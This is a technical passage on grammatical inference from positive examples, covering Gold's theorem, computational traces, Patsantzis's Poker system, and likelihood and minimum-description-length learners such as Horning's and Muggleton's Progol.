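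For the classes to which the condition applies, these pairs are thus never more useful than positive examples, even though half of the strings in them are negative. Pairs can be more useful, however, when some of the data are wrong. One example is the class of languages that lack exactly one bit-string. If a text can contain even one false example, these languages cannot be identified from texts, because a list of all bit-strings could be a text for any of them. In the stream of pairs, the missing string appears in every correct pair, so a learner that counts, for each string, the pairs that do not contain it can eventually identify the missing one despite any finite number of false pairs.

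### Strings with a record of the computation

Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) proved in *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* that even the recursively enumerable languages become identifiable if each positive example comes with a complete and correct computational trace. The trace lists the steps that a fixed machine for the target language takes when it accepts the string. Their model was inspired by language models that learn from worked-out reasoning as well as from answers.

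A learner can avoid over-generalising if each positive example comes with a trace of the states that a finite-state machine passes through as it reads the string. For example, a two-state machine that accepts strings with an even number of ones starts in the state "even". On the string 1010 it moves to "odd" on the first 1, stays there on the 0, returns to "even" on the second 1, and stays there on the last 0. This trace includes every move the machine can make and shows that "even" is an accepting state, so the learner can copy the whole machine from one example. For a larger machine, the learner collects the moves it has seen and assumes that all others lead to rejection. Its guess never contains a string outside the target language, and it is correct once the traces have covered every move that the machine uses in accepting a string.

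A learner that sees traces can also defeat Gold's opponent. A machine for B_i never repeats a state while accepting a string, because if it did, it could go around the loop again and accept strings of any length. A finite-state machine for {0,1}* must repeat a state on any long enough string. Once a trace contains a repeated state, the learner can rule out every B_i. Peng and colleagues also studied traces with errors, and found that the amount of error a learner can tolerate depends on the kind of language.

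These traces give away a great deal, since the learner sees the internal states of a correct machine and can recognise each one when it recurs. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, replaced the states with a few colours that depend only on the language. For bit-strings, three colours are enough, numbered 1 to 3. Each beginning of an example receives a colour according to this rule:

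- Count how many of the symbols 0 and 1 could come next in a string of the language.
- Add 1 if the beginning is itself a string of the language.

The string 10 has three beginnings (the empty string, 1 and 10), and their colours differ in the three languages of the running example.

| Beginning | 1^n0^n | 1^n0^m | {0,1}* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

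In 1^n0^n, for example, only a 1 can follow the empty string, so its colour is 1. After a 1, either symbol can follow, so the colour is 2. In {0,1}*, either symbol can always follow and every prefix belongs to the language, so the colour is always 3. A learner given 10 with the colours 1, 2, 1 can immediately identify which of the three languages is the target.

If one language is strictly contained in another, some string in the smaller language has a different colour in each. The argument starts with a string that belongs only to the larger language.

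1. If some string of the smaller language begins with it, that longer string shows the difference. Its beginning counts as a member in the larger language but not in the smaller one.
2. Otherwise, find the longest beginning of the string that can still be completed within the smaller language. The next symbol could follow this beginning in the larger language but not in the smaller one, so any completion of it shows the difference.

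In both cases the other terms in the sum cannot cancel the difference, because a larger language never has a smaller count. So enumeration works again. The learner guesses the first language on its list that fits all the examples and their colours, and every language that is too large eventually conflicts with one of the colours.

A simpler scheme, which marks only whether each beginning of a string belongs to the language, is not always enough. It works for the languages that lack finitely many strings, because any missing string is the beginning of some string in the language and is therefore marked as not belonging. But every beginning of a string in 1^n0^m is also in 1^n0^m, so all the marks are positive, as they are for {0,1}*. The colours in the table separate the two languages because they also record which symbols could come next.

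Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) proved in *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* that the marks can be reduced much further, to one bit for each whole string, for any countable class of infinite languages. Their simplest scheme goes through all pairs of languages in the class where one is strictly inside the other. For each pair, it picks a string from the smaller language, longer than any picked before, and colours it red in the smaller language and blue in the larger one. All other strings are blue.

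For the three example languages, the scheme might pick 10 to separate 1^n0^n from 1^n0^m, 1100 to separate 1^n0^n from {0,1}*, and 11100 to separate 1^n0^m from {0,1}*. If the target is 1^n0^n, the learner sees 10 in red, which rules out both larger languages because 10 is blue in them.

Whoever adds these colours must know the target and the whole list of candidates, and must have agreed on the scheme with the learner in advance. The red mark on 10 encodes the answer but contains no information about what makes a string belong to 1^n0^n. Comments in computer code and the steps of a worked solution are not codes of this kind.

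Charikar and colleagues therefore looked for a colouring that depends only on the language, so that the same colours would work whatever the other candidates were. They proved that a two-colour version exists, but their proof gives no rule for finding the colours. They also showed that this problem remains for any fixed number of colours, because no colouring in a very broad family, which includes practically every explicit rule, works for all classes. The three-colour rule for beginnings is explicit and depends only on the language, but the number of marks it attaches to a string grows with the string's length.

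## Negative examples the learner makes for itself

An informant, a teacher and a designer of coloured strings must all know the target language to help a learner. Patsantzis's ILP system Poker works without such help. It receives positive examples, uses its own hypotheses to generate more strings, and applies a fixed rule to decide which of these to treat as negative examples.

### How Poker labels strings

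The user gives Poker some labelled positive examples, a background theory and, optionally, unlabelled strings. The user also limits the number of clauses in a hypothesis, the number of strings to generate and the number of invented predicates. Poker then works as follows:

1. Build every hypothesis within the clause limit that accepts the labelled examples.
2. Run these hypotheses to generate new strings, and add them to the user's unlabelled strings.
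3. Take one of these strings, assume that it lies outside the target language, and set aside every hypothesis that accepts it.
4. If the remaining hypotheses still accept all the labelled examples, discard the ones set aside and label the string negative.
5. Otherwise, bring back the ones set aside and label the string positive. It now counts as a labelled example.
6. Go back to step 3 until every string has a label.

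Poker returns the remaining hypotheses and the labels. It can also combine the clauses of these hypotheses into one program and remove any clause that follows from the others.

Poker labels a string positive only when rejecting it would contradict the positive examples, and labels every other string negative. For example, if every hypothesis that accepts 10, 1100 and 111000 also accepts 11110000, then no hypothesis can accept the first three strings and reject the fourth, so 11110000 must be positive.

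### A run with at most three clauses

If a grammar is limited to three clauses and one invented predicate, T, the metarules Identity and Chain allow 24 different rules in grammar notation. These can be combined into 2,324 grammars of one to three rules. Only four of these grammars accept the strings 10, 1100 and 111000.

| Grammar | Language | Accepts 1110 | Accepts 11110000 | Accepts the empty string |
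|---|---|---|---|---|
| S → empty, S → 0S, S → 1S | {0,1}* | yes | yes | yes |
| S → 0, S → 0S, S → 1S | All strings that end in 0 | yes | yes | no |
| S → empty, S → T0, T → 1S | 1^n0^n and the empty string | no | yes | yes |
| S → 10, S → T0, T → 1S | 1^n0^n | no | yes | no |

Suppose Poker generates 1110 first. It assumes that 1110 is negative and sets aside the first two grammars. The other two still accept all the labelled examples, so Poker labels 1110 negative and permanently discards the first two.

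The next string is 11110000. Both remaining grammars accept it, so assuming it is negative leaves no grammar that fits the labelled examples. Poker therefore restores both grammars and labels 11110000 positive.

If the empty string comes next, Poker labels it negative and discards the grammar that contains S → empty. The remaining grammar generates exactly 1^n0^n. In Patsantzis's published run, Poker ended with the same grammar and gave these three strings the same labels.

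A string that all four grammars accept, such as 1111100000, eliminates none of them. This may explain Patsantzis's remark about preliminary experiments that the effect of the user's unlabelled strings depends on how general they are. If all of them came from 1^n0^n, Poker would label them positive and keep the universal grammar.

Pooling the clauses of the grammars that remain can undo the effect of discarding a grammar. Suppose the only unlabelled string is 01. Poker labels it negative and discards the universal grammar, the only one of the four that accepts it. But the remaining grammars together contain the rules S → empty, S → 0S and S → 1S, so the pooled program accepts every string, including 01.

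### Where the information comes from

A teacher who labels 1110 negative gives the learner new information about the target, because the teacher knows the target. Poker's label for 1110 contains no new information, because Poker computed it from the three labelled strings, the background theory, the clause limit and its own labelling rule.

One could reach 1^n0^n from the same starting point without generating strings, by noticing that the last language in the table is a subset of the other three. But no algorithm can decide for all context-free grammars whether one language contains another, so generating strings is a practical substitute for that comparison.

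Poker labels a string negative if even one remaining hypothesis rejects it, so it favours small languages. If one of the remaining languages is a subset of all the others, Poker labels every string outside it negative. Given enough strings, only grammars for that language remain. Poker thus follows the subset principle, under which a learner guesses the smallest language that fits.

There may be no such smallest language. Suppose the only two hypotheses were a grammar for 1^n0^m and a grammar for balanced parentheses, both of which accept the three labelled strings. If 110 came first, Poker would label it negative, leaving only the grammar for balanced parentheses, and would then label 1010 positive. If 1010 came first, Poker would label it negative and 110 positive.

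The clause limit also restricts the learner, by making the number of hypotheses finite. With a fixed limit, Poker can identify any language that has a grammar within the limit:

1. Each hypothesis that lacks some string of the target drops out once that string arrives as a labelled example.
2. After finitely many labelled examples, every remaining language therefore contains the whole target.
3. From then on, Poker labels every string of the target positive and every other string negative.
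4. If it generates enough strings to expose each language that is too large, only grammars for the target remain.

This works because a finite class always has tell-tale sets. It also assumes that Poker doesn't pool the clauses, since two correct grammars may use the same helper symbol for different purposes.

Gold's theorem still applies to Poker, because Poker is a fixed rule for turning positive examples into guesses. It could not identify all context-free languages, however many negative examples it made for itself.

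### When the target is larger than the sample suggests

Suppose the target is 1^n0^m, but the labelled strings are again 10, 1100 and 111000. A grammar for 1^n0^m needs four clauses, so let the limit be four. Poker's hypotheses now include the correct grammar, with the rules S → empty, S → 1S, S → T0 and T → 1S.

The remaining candidate grammars also include the one for 1^n0^n, which accepts the labelled examples but rejects the unlabelled string 110. Poker therefore labels 110 negative, although it belongs to the target language, and discards the correct grammar. The discard is permanent, so additional unlabelled strings can't bring that grammar back.

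The same thing would have happened in Patsantzis's published run if the user had wanted 1^n0^m. The table for that run refers to 100 unlabelled strings, though the accompanying text mentions 30. These are probably the 100 strings in 1^n0^m with at most 18 symbols, since nine of those belong to 1^n0^n and the table lists nine positive strings. With 1^n0^m as the target, all 100 would be positive, and Poker would have mislabelled 91 of them.

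Including 110 among the labelled examples prevents this error, because the grammar for 1^n0^n then never becomes a hypothesis. Poker depends on the labelled examples to rule out languages that are too small, because its negative examples rule out only languages that are too large.

### When the clause limit is too loose

The limit must also be low enough to exclude grammars that merely list the sample. Seven clauses are enough for such a grammar:

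S → 10, S → 1A
A → B0
B → 10, B → 1C
C → D0
D → 10

Here A, B, C and D are invented symbols. B generates 10 and 1100, so S generates 10, 1100 and 111000, and nothing else.

With a limit of seven or more, this grammar rejects every unlabelled string that is not in the sample. It also accepts all the labelled examples, so Poker can always label a new string negative without contradiction. Poker labels 11110000 negative and so discards every grammar for 1^n0^n. Generating more strings makes the over-fitting worse, because it eliminates more of the grammars that generalise.

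Errors can occur before the limit is high enough for complete memorisation. Five clauses generate any number of ones followed by one, two or three zeros:

S → 1S, S → 0, S → 00, S → 0T
T → 00

This five-clause grammar accepts the labelled examples but rejects 11110000. If Poker considers 11110000 first, it labels that string negative and can no longer learn 1^n0^n. If it considers 1110 first, it discards this grammar, which accepts 1110.

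The right limit therefore depends on the target, and it differs among Patsantzis's six test languages. The table gives a short grammar for each.

| Target | Rules | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1^n0^n | S → 10, S → T0, T → 1S | 3 |
| 1^n0^m | S → empty, S → 1S, S → T0, T → 1S | 4 |
| Even number of ones | S → empty, S → 0S, S → TT, T → 1S | 4 |
| Balanced parentheses | S → empty, S → TU, T → 1S, U → 0S | 4 |
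| As many ones as zeros | S → empty, S → TU, S → UT, T → 1S, U → 0S | 5 |
| Palindromes | S → empty, S → 0, S → 1, S → 0S0, S → 1S1 | 5 |

The last two rules for palindromes are instances of the additional metarule Tri-Chain.

A limit of three clauses works for 1^n0^n but excludes 1^n0^m. A limit of five allows all six languages, but also the grammar with at most three zeros. The limits used in the experiments are given in the published code, not in the paper, and Patsantzis chose such settings in preliminary experiments on one to ten random samples. Poker does not need a background theory for each target, but the choice of clause limit can still bring in some knowledge of the target.

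Patsantzis, who developed Poker, has recognised this danger in meta-interpretive learning generally. In the forum thread *Can ILP learn geometry rules with floating point numbers*, opened by kwon-young, Patsantzis wrote that it is easy to slip into knowing the desired program in advance and forcing the learner to find it. In another post there, Patsantzis called choosing the right second-order clauses in some respects a much bigger problem than searching a large space of programs efficiently.

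### Accepting one example or all of them

Patsantzis's pseudocode describes the first step more loosely than the version above. It collects every hypothesis within the limit that accepts at least one labelled example, whereas the proof in the appendix requires each initial hypothesis to accept all the labelled examples, and this difference affects the result.

Under the looser version, these three hypotheses are in the initial set even with a limit of three clauses:

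- S → 10 accepts only the string 10.
- S → 1S, S → 00 accepts 1100 and all other strings made of ones followed by exactly two zeros.
- S → 1S, S → 0T, T → 00 accepts 111000 and all other strings made of ones followed by exactly three zeros.

Together they accept all the labelled examples, and none accepts 11110000. If the check in step 4 only requires that some remaining hypothesis accept each example, Poker labels 11110000 negative and discards 1^n0^n. The published run labelled 11110000 positive, so it must have used the stricter version of the check or some further restriction.

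The looser version lets Poker assemble a large program from parts. Patsantzis reports that Poker learned a seven-clause program for a fractal called the dragon curve by constructing and pooling two four-clause programs that share a clause for the empty string. Neither program alone could have accepted all of the language's strings, because four clauses are too few to handle every symbol.

### The theorem about unlabelled examples

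Patsantzis's main theorem is that the probability of a correct hypothesis "increases monotonically with the number of unlabelled examples". The proof in the appendix uses four lemmas:

1. The initial hypotheses include every correct hypothesis within the limit.
2. After Poker discards the hypotheses that accept a string, none of the remaining ones accepts it.
3. If the string really is negative, every discarded hypothesis was incorrect.
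4. If there are n initial hypotheses and m of them are correct, n − m negative strings are enough to eliminate the rest.

The third lemma assumes that the string lies outside the target. Poker doesn't have this information when it labels a string, and the proof doesn't cover unlabelled strings that belong to the target. Such a string does no harm if Poker relabels it positive. But if some remaining hypothesis rejects it, Poker labels it negative and discards every correct hypothesis.

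One more unlabelled string can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the target is {0,1}*, with the same three labelled examples, pooling and a limit of three clauses. With no unlabelled strings, Poker keeps all four grammars, and the pooled program correctly accepts every string. With the single unlabelled string 1110, Poker keeps only the two grammars that reject 1110, and the pooled program generates 1^n0^n and the empty string, so the probability of a correct hypothesis drops from one to zero.

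The theorem needs the extra condition that every initial hypothesis accepts every string of the target, so that the target is the smallest language within the clause limit that contains the labelled examples. Poker then never mislabels a string, and a new string can only eliminate wrong hypotheses. The condition holds for 1^n0^n in the three-clause example, but it fails when the target is 1^n0^m and the labelled strings all belong to 1^n0^n. It also fails whenever the clause limit allows a grammar that lists only the sample and the target contains other strings.

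The condition is also necessary for a guarantee that covers all unlabelled strings. If some initial hypothesis rejects a string of the target, Poker will mislabel that string whenever it comes first.

According to the fourth lemma, n − m is the least number of negative strings that suffices. It is only an upper bound on that number, since a single string can eliminate several hypotheses. In the three-clause example, n − m is three, but two strings, 1110 and the empty string, eliminate all three wrong grammars.

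Patsantzis concedes that the labelling is "not without error" and adds that its accuracy grows with the number of unlabelled examples. This is reasonable for languages that are too large, since a longer list of strings is more likely to expose them. It does not apply to languages that are too small. To discard one, Poker would have to assume that a string inside it is negative, and this would also discard the larger target, which accepts the same string.

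### Experiments with bit-string languages

Patsantzis tested Poker on the six bit-string languages, using the same three background predicates for each, and compared it with the ILP system Louise. For each language, a handwritten grammar supplied positive training examples and positive and negative test examples. Patsantzis varied the number of labelled examples and the number of generated strings, and used 100 random samples for each setting.

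The true positive rate is the share of test strings in the target language that a learned grammar accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of test strings outside it that the grammar rejects. The universal grammar, which accepts every string, has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

| Learner | True positive rate | True negative rate |
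|---|---|---|
| Poker, no generated strings | highest | lowest |
| Poker, more and more generated strings | rises to its maximum | rises to its maximum |

Louise over-generalised on every language, however many labelled examples it was given. With enough generated strings, Poker learned correct grammars and labelled the strings correctly.

Patsantzis attributes the errors Poker makes when it generates few strings to over-generalisation. That explains a low true negative rate, but not a drop in the true positive rate. The true positive rate was at its maximum with no generated strings, so if it rose as Poker generated more, it must have dropped first. A drop means that Poker was rejecting strings in the target language, as one would expect if it had wrongly labelled some of them negative.

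The later recovery is harder to explain. According to the pseudocode, Poker never adds a hypothesis after the first step, so processing more strings at the end of the same list can't make the final program accept more. Either generating more strings must change which ones Poker considers first, or some other part of the implementation must differ from the pseudocode.

The experiments evaluated Poker's labels differently from its grammars, by checking each labelled string against the handwritten grammar. The "true positive rate" of a labelling is the share of strings labelled positive that belong to the target, usually called precision. Wrongly labelling a target string negative therefore lowers the true negative rate, not the true positive rate.

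The results are good evidence that self-made negative examples can prevent over-generalisation when the other settings suit the target. They are weaker evidence about the case where the labelled sample is too narrow. The training strings were drawn at random from the target, so a sample from 1^n0^m would probably soon include a string such as 110, which would rule out 1^n0^n. The experiments also did not measure how the results depend on the clause limit, which could have shown when Poker starts to memorise.

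### Experiments with fractals

The other experiments used L-systems, which replace all the symbols of a string at once. In the handwritten grammar for the dragon curve, f becomes f+g, g becomes f−g, and the signs stay as they are. Starting from f, the string becomes f+g after one step and f+g+f−g after two. A program can draw the curve by reading f and g as "move forward", + as "turn right" and − as "turn left".

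Patsantzis represented these languages with a three-argument predicate that relates a string to its rewritten version. The learners had to find programs for the dragon, Hilbert and Koch curves and the Sierpinski triangle. All four tasks used the same six background symbols, though a symbol's role could differ between tasks. For example, f is replaced in the dragon and Koch curves but stays unchanged in the Hilbert curve.

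The Hilbert curve needs a larger program than the dragon curve. Its rules replace x and y with eleven symbols each. Under the normal form for L-systems, the program needs at least 16 clauses: six for each replacement, three for the symbols that stay the same and one for the empty string. The version in kwon-young's thread has six clauses because it omits the invented predicates and writes each replacement out in full.

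The experiments measured generative accuracy, the share of a learned program's generated strings that the handwritten grammar accepts. Poker's accuracy rose and its programs became shorter as the number of generated strings increased. Louise's accuracy fell and its programs became longer as it received more labelled examples.

Generative accuracy detects over-generalisation but not over-fitting, since a program that could produce only one correct string would score 100%. The same problem of breadth arises for generation in the limit. The increase in accuracy therefore shows that Poker produced fewer invalid strings, but not that it learned each L-system completely.

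### The choice of baseline

Louise was the only baseline in the reported experiments, and its design explains why it failed. The system, described in *Louise* (Patsantzis and Muggleton, 2019), first constructs the most general program in its hypothesis space and then removes redundant clauses. *Top Program Construction and Reduction for polynomial time Meta-Interpretive Learning* (Patsantzis and Muggleton, 2021) defines this "Top program" as the set of clauses in all correct hypotheses. It also proves that an algorithm can construct the Top program in polynomial time from a finite number of examples, which avoids searching through all combinations of clauses.

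Without negative examples, every hypothesis that accepts the positive examples counts as correct. For the examples 10, 1100 and 111000, and hypotheses of at most three clauses, the Top program would contain the rules of all four grammars in the earlier table, including the universal grammar. Removing redundant clauses shortens the program but does not make its language smaller.

Poker extends the algorithm used by Louise, and without generated strings it cannot remove over-general hypotheses either. The comparison with Louise therefore mostly repeats the comparison of Poker with and without generated strings. It isolates the effect of those strings but does not show how Poker compares with other ways of learning from positive examples.

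Patsantzis also considered two other ILP systems, Aleph and Popper. In preliminary experiments, both performed poorly without negative examples, and Popper's developers confirmed privately that one should not expect it to learn context-free grammars under those conditions. Patsantzis knew of no other ILP system that generates new examples during learning.

Comparing Poker with learners from grammatical inference would have been a harder test. Yoshinaka's learner with k = l = 1, for example, finds 1^n0^n from 10 and 1100 without any generated strings. Another useful baseline would choose, from Poker's initial hypotheses, one whose language lies inside the others, judging by a fixed set of test strings. If it did as well as Poker, the clause limit and the preference for small languages would explain Poker's success.

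## Probability and description length in place of negative examples

Poker labels a string negative whenever the positive examples allow it, regardless of how probable it was that the string would appear among them. A learner can use that probability if the examples are drawn at random from the target language. If a string would probably have appeared by now had it belonged to the target, its absence is evidence against every language that contains it.

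### Missing strings as evidence

Suppose the length of each example is given, and the example is drawn at random from the target's strings of that length, all equally probable. If the target is 1^n0^n, an example of length 2 must be 10, because the language has no other string of that length. If the target is 1^n0^m, the example could be 10 or 11, so 10 has a probability of 1/2. If the target is {0,1}*, 10 has a probability of 1/4.

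| Example | Probability if the target is 1^n0^n | If it is 1^n0^m | If it is {0,1}* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1100 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/16 |
| 111000 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| All three | 1 | 1/24 | 1/4,096 |

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data. All three languages fit the strings, but their likelihoods differ greatly. The sample is 4 × 16 × 64 = 4,096 times as probable under 1^n0^n as under {0,1}*, and 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 times as probable as under 1^n0^m. If 11110000 comes next, these ratios rise to about a million and 120.

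This evidence can mislead. If the target is 1^n0^m, one sample in 24 with these lengths will consist of strings from 1^n0^n. The probability falls to 1 in 39,916,800 for ten examples of lengths 2, 4 and so on up to 20. A random source will almost never produce such a text, though Gold's opponent could present one on purpose.

Repetition also becomes informative. Seeing the string 10 ten times in a row is 1,024 times as probable under 1^n0^n as under 1^n0^m, because under 1^n0^m we would expect half of the examples of length 2 to be 11.

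Small differences between languages still take many examples to detect. If one language is {0,1}* and another lacks only one string of length 20, a million examples of that length, none of them the missing string, favour the smaller language by less than three to one.

### Counting bits

Likelihood favours small languages, so it does not reject the memorised set {10, 1100, 111000}. If the string lengths are fixed, this set and 1^n0^n have the same likelihood, because each has exactly one string of each length in the sample. If the lengths are random as well, the memorised set can have the higher likelihood. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, showed that no hypothesis can give a sample a higher probability than one that copies the frequencies observed in it.

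Likelihood alone favours a grammar that simply lists the examples, so something else has to count against it. A Bayesian learner multiplies the likelihood by a prior, the probability it gives each grammar before seeing any examples. If the prior favours simple grammars, long lists start at a disadvantage. A learner that follows the minimum description length principle picks the grammar that minimises the total number of bits needed to write down both the grammar and the examples with the grammar's help.

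The two methods agree if a grammar that takes k bits has prior probability 2^−k, because in the best code an example with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits. The code for grammars must let a reader tell where each grammar ends. As a result, at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) emphasises, so no code can make every grammar short.

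A simple code for grammars with no helper symbols starts with the number of rules, written as that many ones followed by a zero. The right-hand side of each rule follows, with two bits for each 0, 1 or S and two bits for a mark that ends the rule. The grammar for 1^n0^n takes 17 bits, three for the number of rules and 14 for the seven symbols and marks.

| Language | Rules | Bits for the grammar | Bits for the three strings, given their lengths | Total |
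|---|---|---|---|---|
| {10, 1100, 111000} | S → 10, S → 1100, S → 111000 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| 1^n0^n | S → 10, S → 1S0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1^n0^m | S → empty, S → 1S, S → 1S0 | 20 | 4.6 | 24.6 |
| {0,1}* | S → empty, S → 0S, S → 1S | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| 1^n0^n and the empty string | S → empty, S → 1S0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The target does better than the other three languages from the running example but worse than the language in the last row, which differs from the target only by including the empty string. The lengths of the examples are given, so the absence of the empty string from them does not count against that grammar.

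The remedy is to make each grammar account for the lengths as well. Suppose every rule in a grammar is equally likely at each step. The rules S → 10 and S → 1S0 then produce 10 with probability 1/2, 1100 with probability 1/4, and so on. The rules S → empty and S → 1S0 need one more step to produce each string, which adds one bit per example. The next table gives the totals, rounded to whole bits, as the strings of 1^n0^n arrive in order of length.

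| Language | 1 example | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The examples only | 8 | 21 | 39 | 61 | 88 |
| 1^n0^n and the empty string | 15 | 18 | 22 | 27 | 33 |
| 1^n0^n | 18 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 32 |
| 1^n0^m | 23 | 28 | 34 | 42 | 52 |
| {0,1}* | 23 | 31 | 42 | 56 | 73 |

A learner that compares these five memorises the first example, then guesses 1^n0^n with the empty string, and from the fifth example on guesses 1^n0^n without it. The learner rules out the empty string even though it has seen no negative examples.

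Counting the bits needed to encode the examples, as well as those for the grammar, is essential to prevent over-generalisation. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* also describes a learner that picks the shortest hypothesis consistent with the data. If the target has a k-bit description, a number of examples proportional to k/ε is enough to reduce the error on new examples to ε. With positive examples only, this guarantee does not prevent over-generalisation, because the hypothesis that accepts all strings then has no error, as Clark and Thollard point out in *Partially Distribution-Free Learning of Regular Languages from Positive Samples*.

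The problem arises with the language of binary strings that have an even number of ones. In the code above, its grammar (S → empty, S → 0S, S → 1S1S) takes 22 bits, while the grammar for {0,1}*, the set of all binary strings, takes 18. The shorter grammar also fits every example, so a learner that minimises only the length of the grammar will never choose the correct one.

### Horning's theorem

Horning worked through almost the same comparison in 1969, with ten strings that Jerome Feldman had used. Written in zeros and ones, they are 0, 00, 11, 011, 101, 0101, 1001, 00101, 0011 and 1100, and all have an even number of ones. Horning compared the universal grammar for non-empty strings, which has four rules, with this one:

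S → 0, S → 0S, S → 1A
A → 1, A → 0A, A → 1S

Under Horning's code, the universal grammar takes 15 bits and the tighter grammar 23. Each symbol in a string requires a choice among four rules in the universal grammar, which takes two bits, and among three in the tighter grammar, which takes about 1.58. The ten strings contain 32 symbols, so the total for grammar and strings is 79 bits with the universal grammar and about 73.7 with the tighter one. This makes the tighter grammar about 39 times as probable. (Horning rounded the logarithm and got 44.) The tighter grammar's savings on the strings outweigh its eight extra bits after 20 symbols.

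Horning then proved that a learner can rely on such comparisons. The hypotheses are context-free grammars with a probability for each rule, and the target grammar generates the examples independently of one another. After each example, the learner does the following:

1. Go through the grammars, roughly from the highest prior to the lowest, until one accepts every example.
2. Multiply this grammar's prior by its likelihood to get its score.
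3. Ignore every grammar whose prior is below that score. A likelihood is never more than 1, so such a grammar cannot win.
4. Score the finitely many grammars that remain and guess the best.

The probability that the learner guesses anything but the best grammar for the target approaches zero as the number of examples grows. The proof divides the wrong grammars into two groups. The first is infinite, but the priors of its grammars add up to very little, so the learner is unlikely to guess any of them from a random sample. The second is finite, and the likelihood of each grammar in it tends to shrink by some factor, relative to the target's, with every example.

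The prior affects the speed of learning but not the final result, provided it gives the target some probability. In practice, speed matters a lot. Depending on the code, several hundred to a few thousand finite-state grammars are no more complex than the six-rule grammar above, and only about 20 of them accept the ten strings. Horning's program had to discard most of the others in groups to find grammars with three or more helper symbols in a few minutes of computer time.

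A learner can also do without the prior and treat missing strings directly as negative examples. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* sketches a proof that uses this approach. The learner has a list of languages and a fixed ordering of strings. For each n, it calculates how many examples it would need from each of the first n languages before all of that language's strings among the first n would almost certainly have appeared. It takes the largest of these numbers. Once it has seen that many examples, it guesses the first language on its list that contains whichever of the first n strings have appeared and none of the rest.

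Suppose the target language is 1^k0^k with k ≥ 1, and the learner considers the first n = 7 strings, which are the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. When the learner has seen 10 many times and none of the others, it treats the other six as negative examples. If it chooses its sample sizes so that the risk of a mistake is at most 1/2 for n = 1, 1/4 for n = 2, 1/8 for n = 3 and so on, then with probability 1 it will make only finitely many mistakes.

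### What the learner must know about the probabilities

To work out those sample sizes, the learner needs some idea of how probable each string is in each language. Kapur and Bilardi (1992) showed in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* that a lower bound on each probability is enough. Suppose the learner knows that if the target is {0,1}*, each example has a probability of at least 1/100 of being 01. If 1,000 examples go by without 01, the learner can drop {0,1}* with a risk of error of about 1 in 23,000. This method lets it learn any family of languages for which a program can decide membership.

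Dana Angluin extended Horning's result beyond context-free grammars in 1988. According to Heinz, Angluin's learner can identify even the recursively enumerable languages, provided that a program can list the possible probability distributions and approximate their probabilities.

Angluin also found that random examples do not help if the learner has to succeed whatever the probabilities are. Kapur and Bilardi, in *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input*, sharpened this result for families in which a program can decide membership. A learner can identify such a family with probability above 1/2, without any assumption about the distribution, if and only if a learner can identify it from every text.

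The class that contains {0,1}* and the languages B_i, where B_i holds all bit-strings with at most i symbols, shows why. Gold's opponent can no longer choose the order of the examples, but it can choose their probabilities:

1. It starts with equal probabilities for the strings of B_1. If the learner can identify B_1 with a probability above 1/2, then after some number of examples its guess is more likely than not to be B_1.
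2. The opponent gives the longer strings of B_2 so little probability that they will almost certainly not appear among those examples. It then finds a later point at which the learner is more likely than not to guess B_2.
3. It continues in the same way with B_3, B_4 and so on.

The finished distribution gives every bit-string some probability, so the target is {0,1}*. But with probability above 1/2, the learner keeps going back to guessing one of the B_i, so it fails.

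An assumption about the source can also make learning fast. Clark and Thollard assume that the strings come from a finite-state machine with a probability for each move, and that for any two of its states, some ending follows one noticeably more often than the other. Their learner uses these frequencies to tell states apart, whereas RPNI needs negative examples. The number of examples their learner needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, and with high probability its guess contains no string outside the target and misses only a small share of the examples. Stolcke and Omohundro also merge states and helper symbols using positive examples only, and use the product of prior and likelihood to choose merges and decide when to stop.

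### Scoring logic programs

Inductive logic programming has had a method of this kind since 1996, when Muggleton, in *Learning from Positive Data*, set out to find a compromise between the language of all strings and the list of examples. The method uses a probability distribution over all possible instances, true or false. The generality of a hypothesis, g, is the probability that a random instance satisfies it. If the examples are random instances that satisfy the target, then a hypothesis that fits all m of them has a score of

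prior × (1/g)^m

For bit-strings, suppose that one coin flip before each symbol determines whether the string ends there, and another determines the symbol. The universal language then has generality 1, 1^n0^m has 32/45 and 1^n0^n has 1/30. After three examples, before counting the priors, 1^n0^n is ahead of {0,1}* by 30^3 = 27,000 to 1 and ahead of 1^n0^m by about 9,700 to 1. These odds are higher than in the first table because the examples' even lengths now count as evidence. The memorised set has a generality just under 1/30, which puts it ahead of 1^n0^n by less than a tenth of a per cent, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

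Muggleton proved that the expected error after m positive examples is at most (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m. For a similar learner given both positive and negative examples, the bound is (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m. After 100 examples the bounds are 11.5% and 10.7%, so negative examples hardly improve the guarantee.

However, the theorem covers only hypotheses with a generality of at most 1/2, which excludes {0,1}* and 1^n0^m in the example above. Muggleton considers this a mild restriction, because if a language exceeds the limit, its complement does not. But positive examples of a language are negative examples of its complement, so a learner that switched to the complement would learn from negative examples only. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the probabilities with which a teacher picks the target, an assumption Muggleton calls worrying.

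The score itself works for any generality. Muggleton built it into the ILP system Progol4.2, which estimates a hypothesis's generality by generating random instances and counting how many the hypothesis accepts. Poker also generates strings, but it labels them one by one and discards hypotheses accordingly, whereas Progol4.2 never has to label any particular instance false.

Muggleton tested Progol4.2 on a classification of animals, on illegal positions in a chess endgame and on a small English grammar, with between 5 and 1,280 examples. Its accuracy was above the guaranteed level at every sample size. For the animals and the grammar, it needed fewer examples when all were positive than when some were negative, but for the chess positions it needed more. In the grammar task, only about 4 in 10,000 random sentences were grammatical, so Muggleton adjusted the distribution to make half of them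 grammatical.

### Do children hear random samples?

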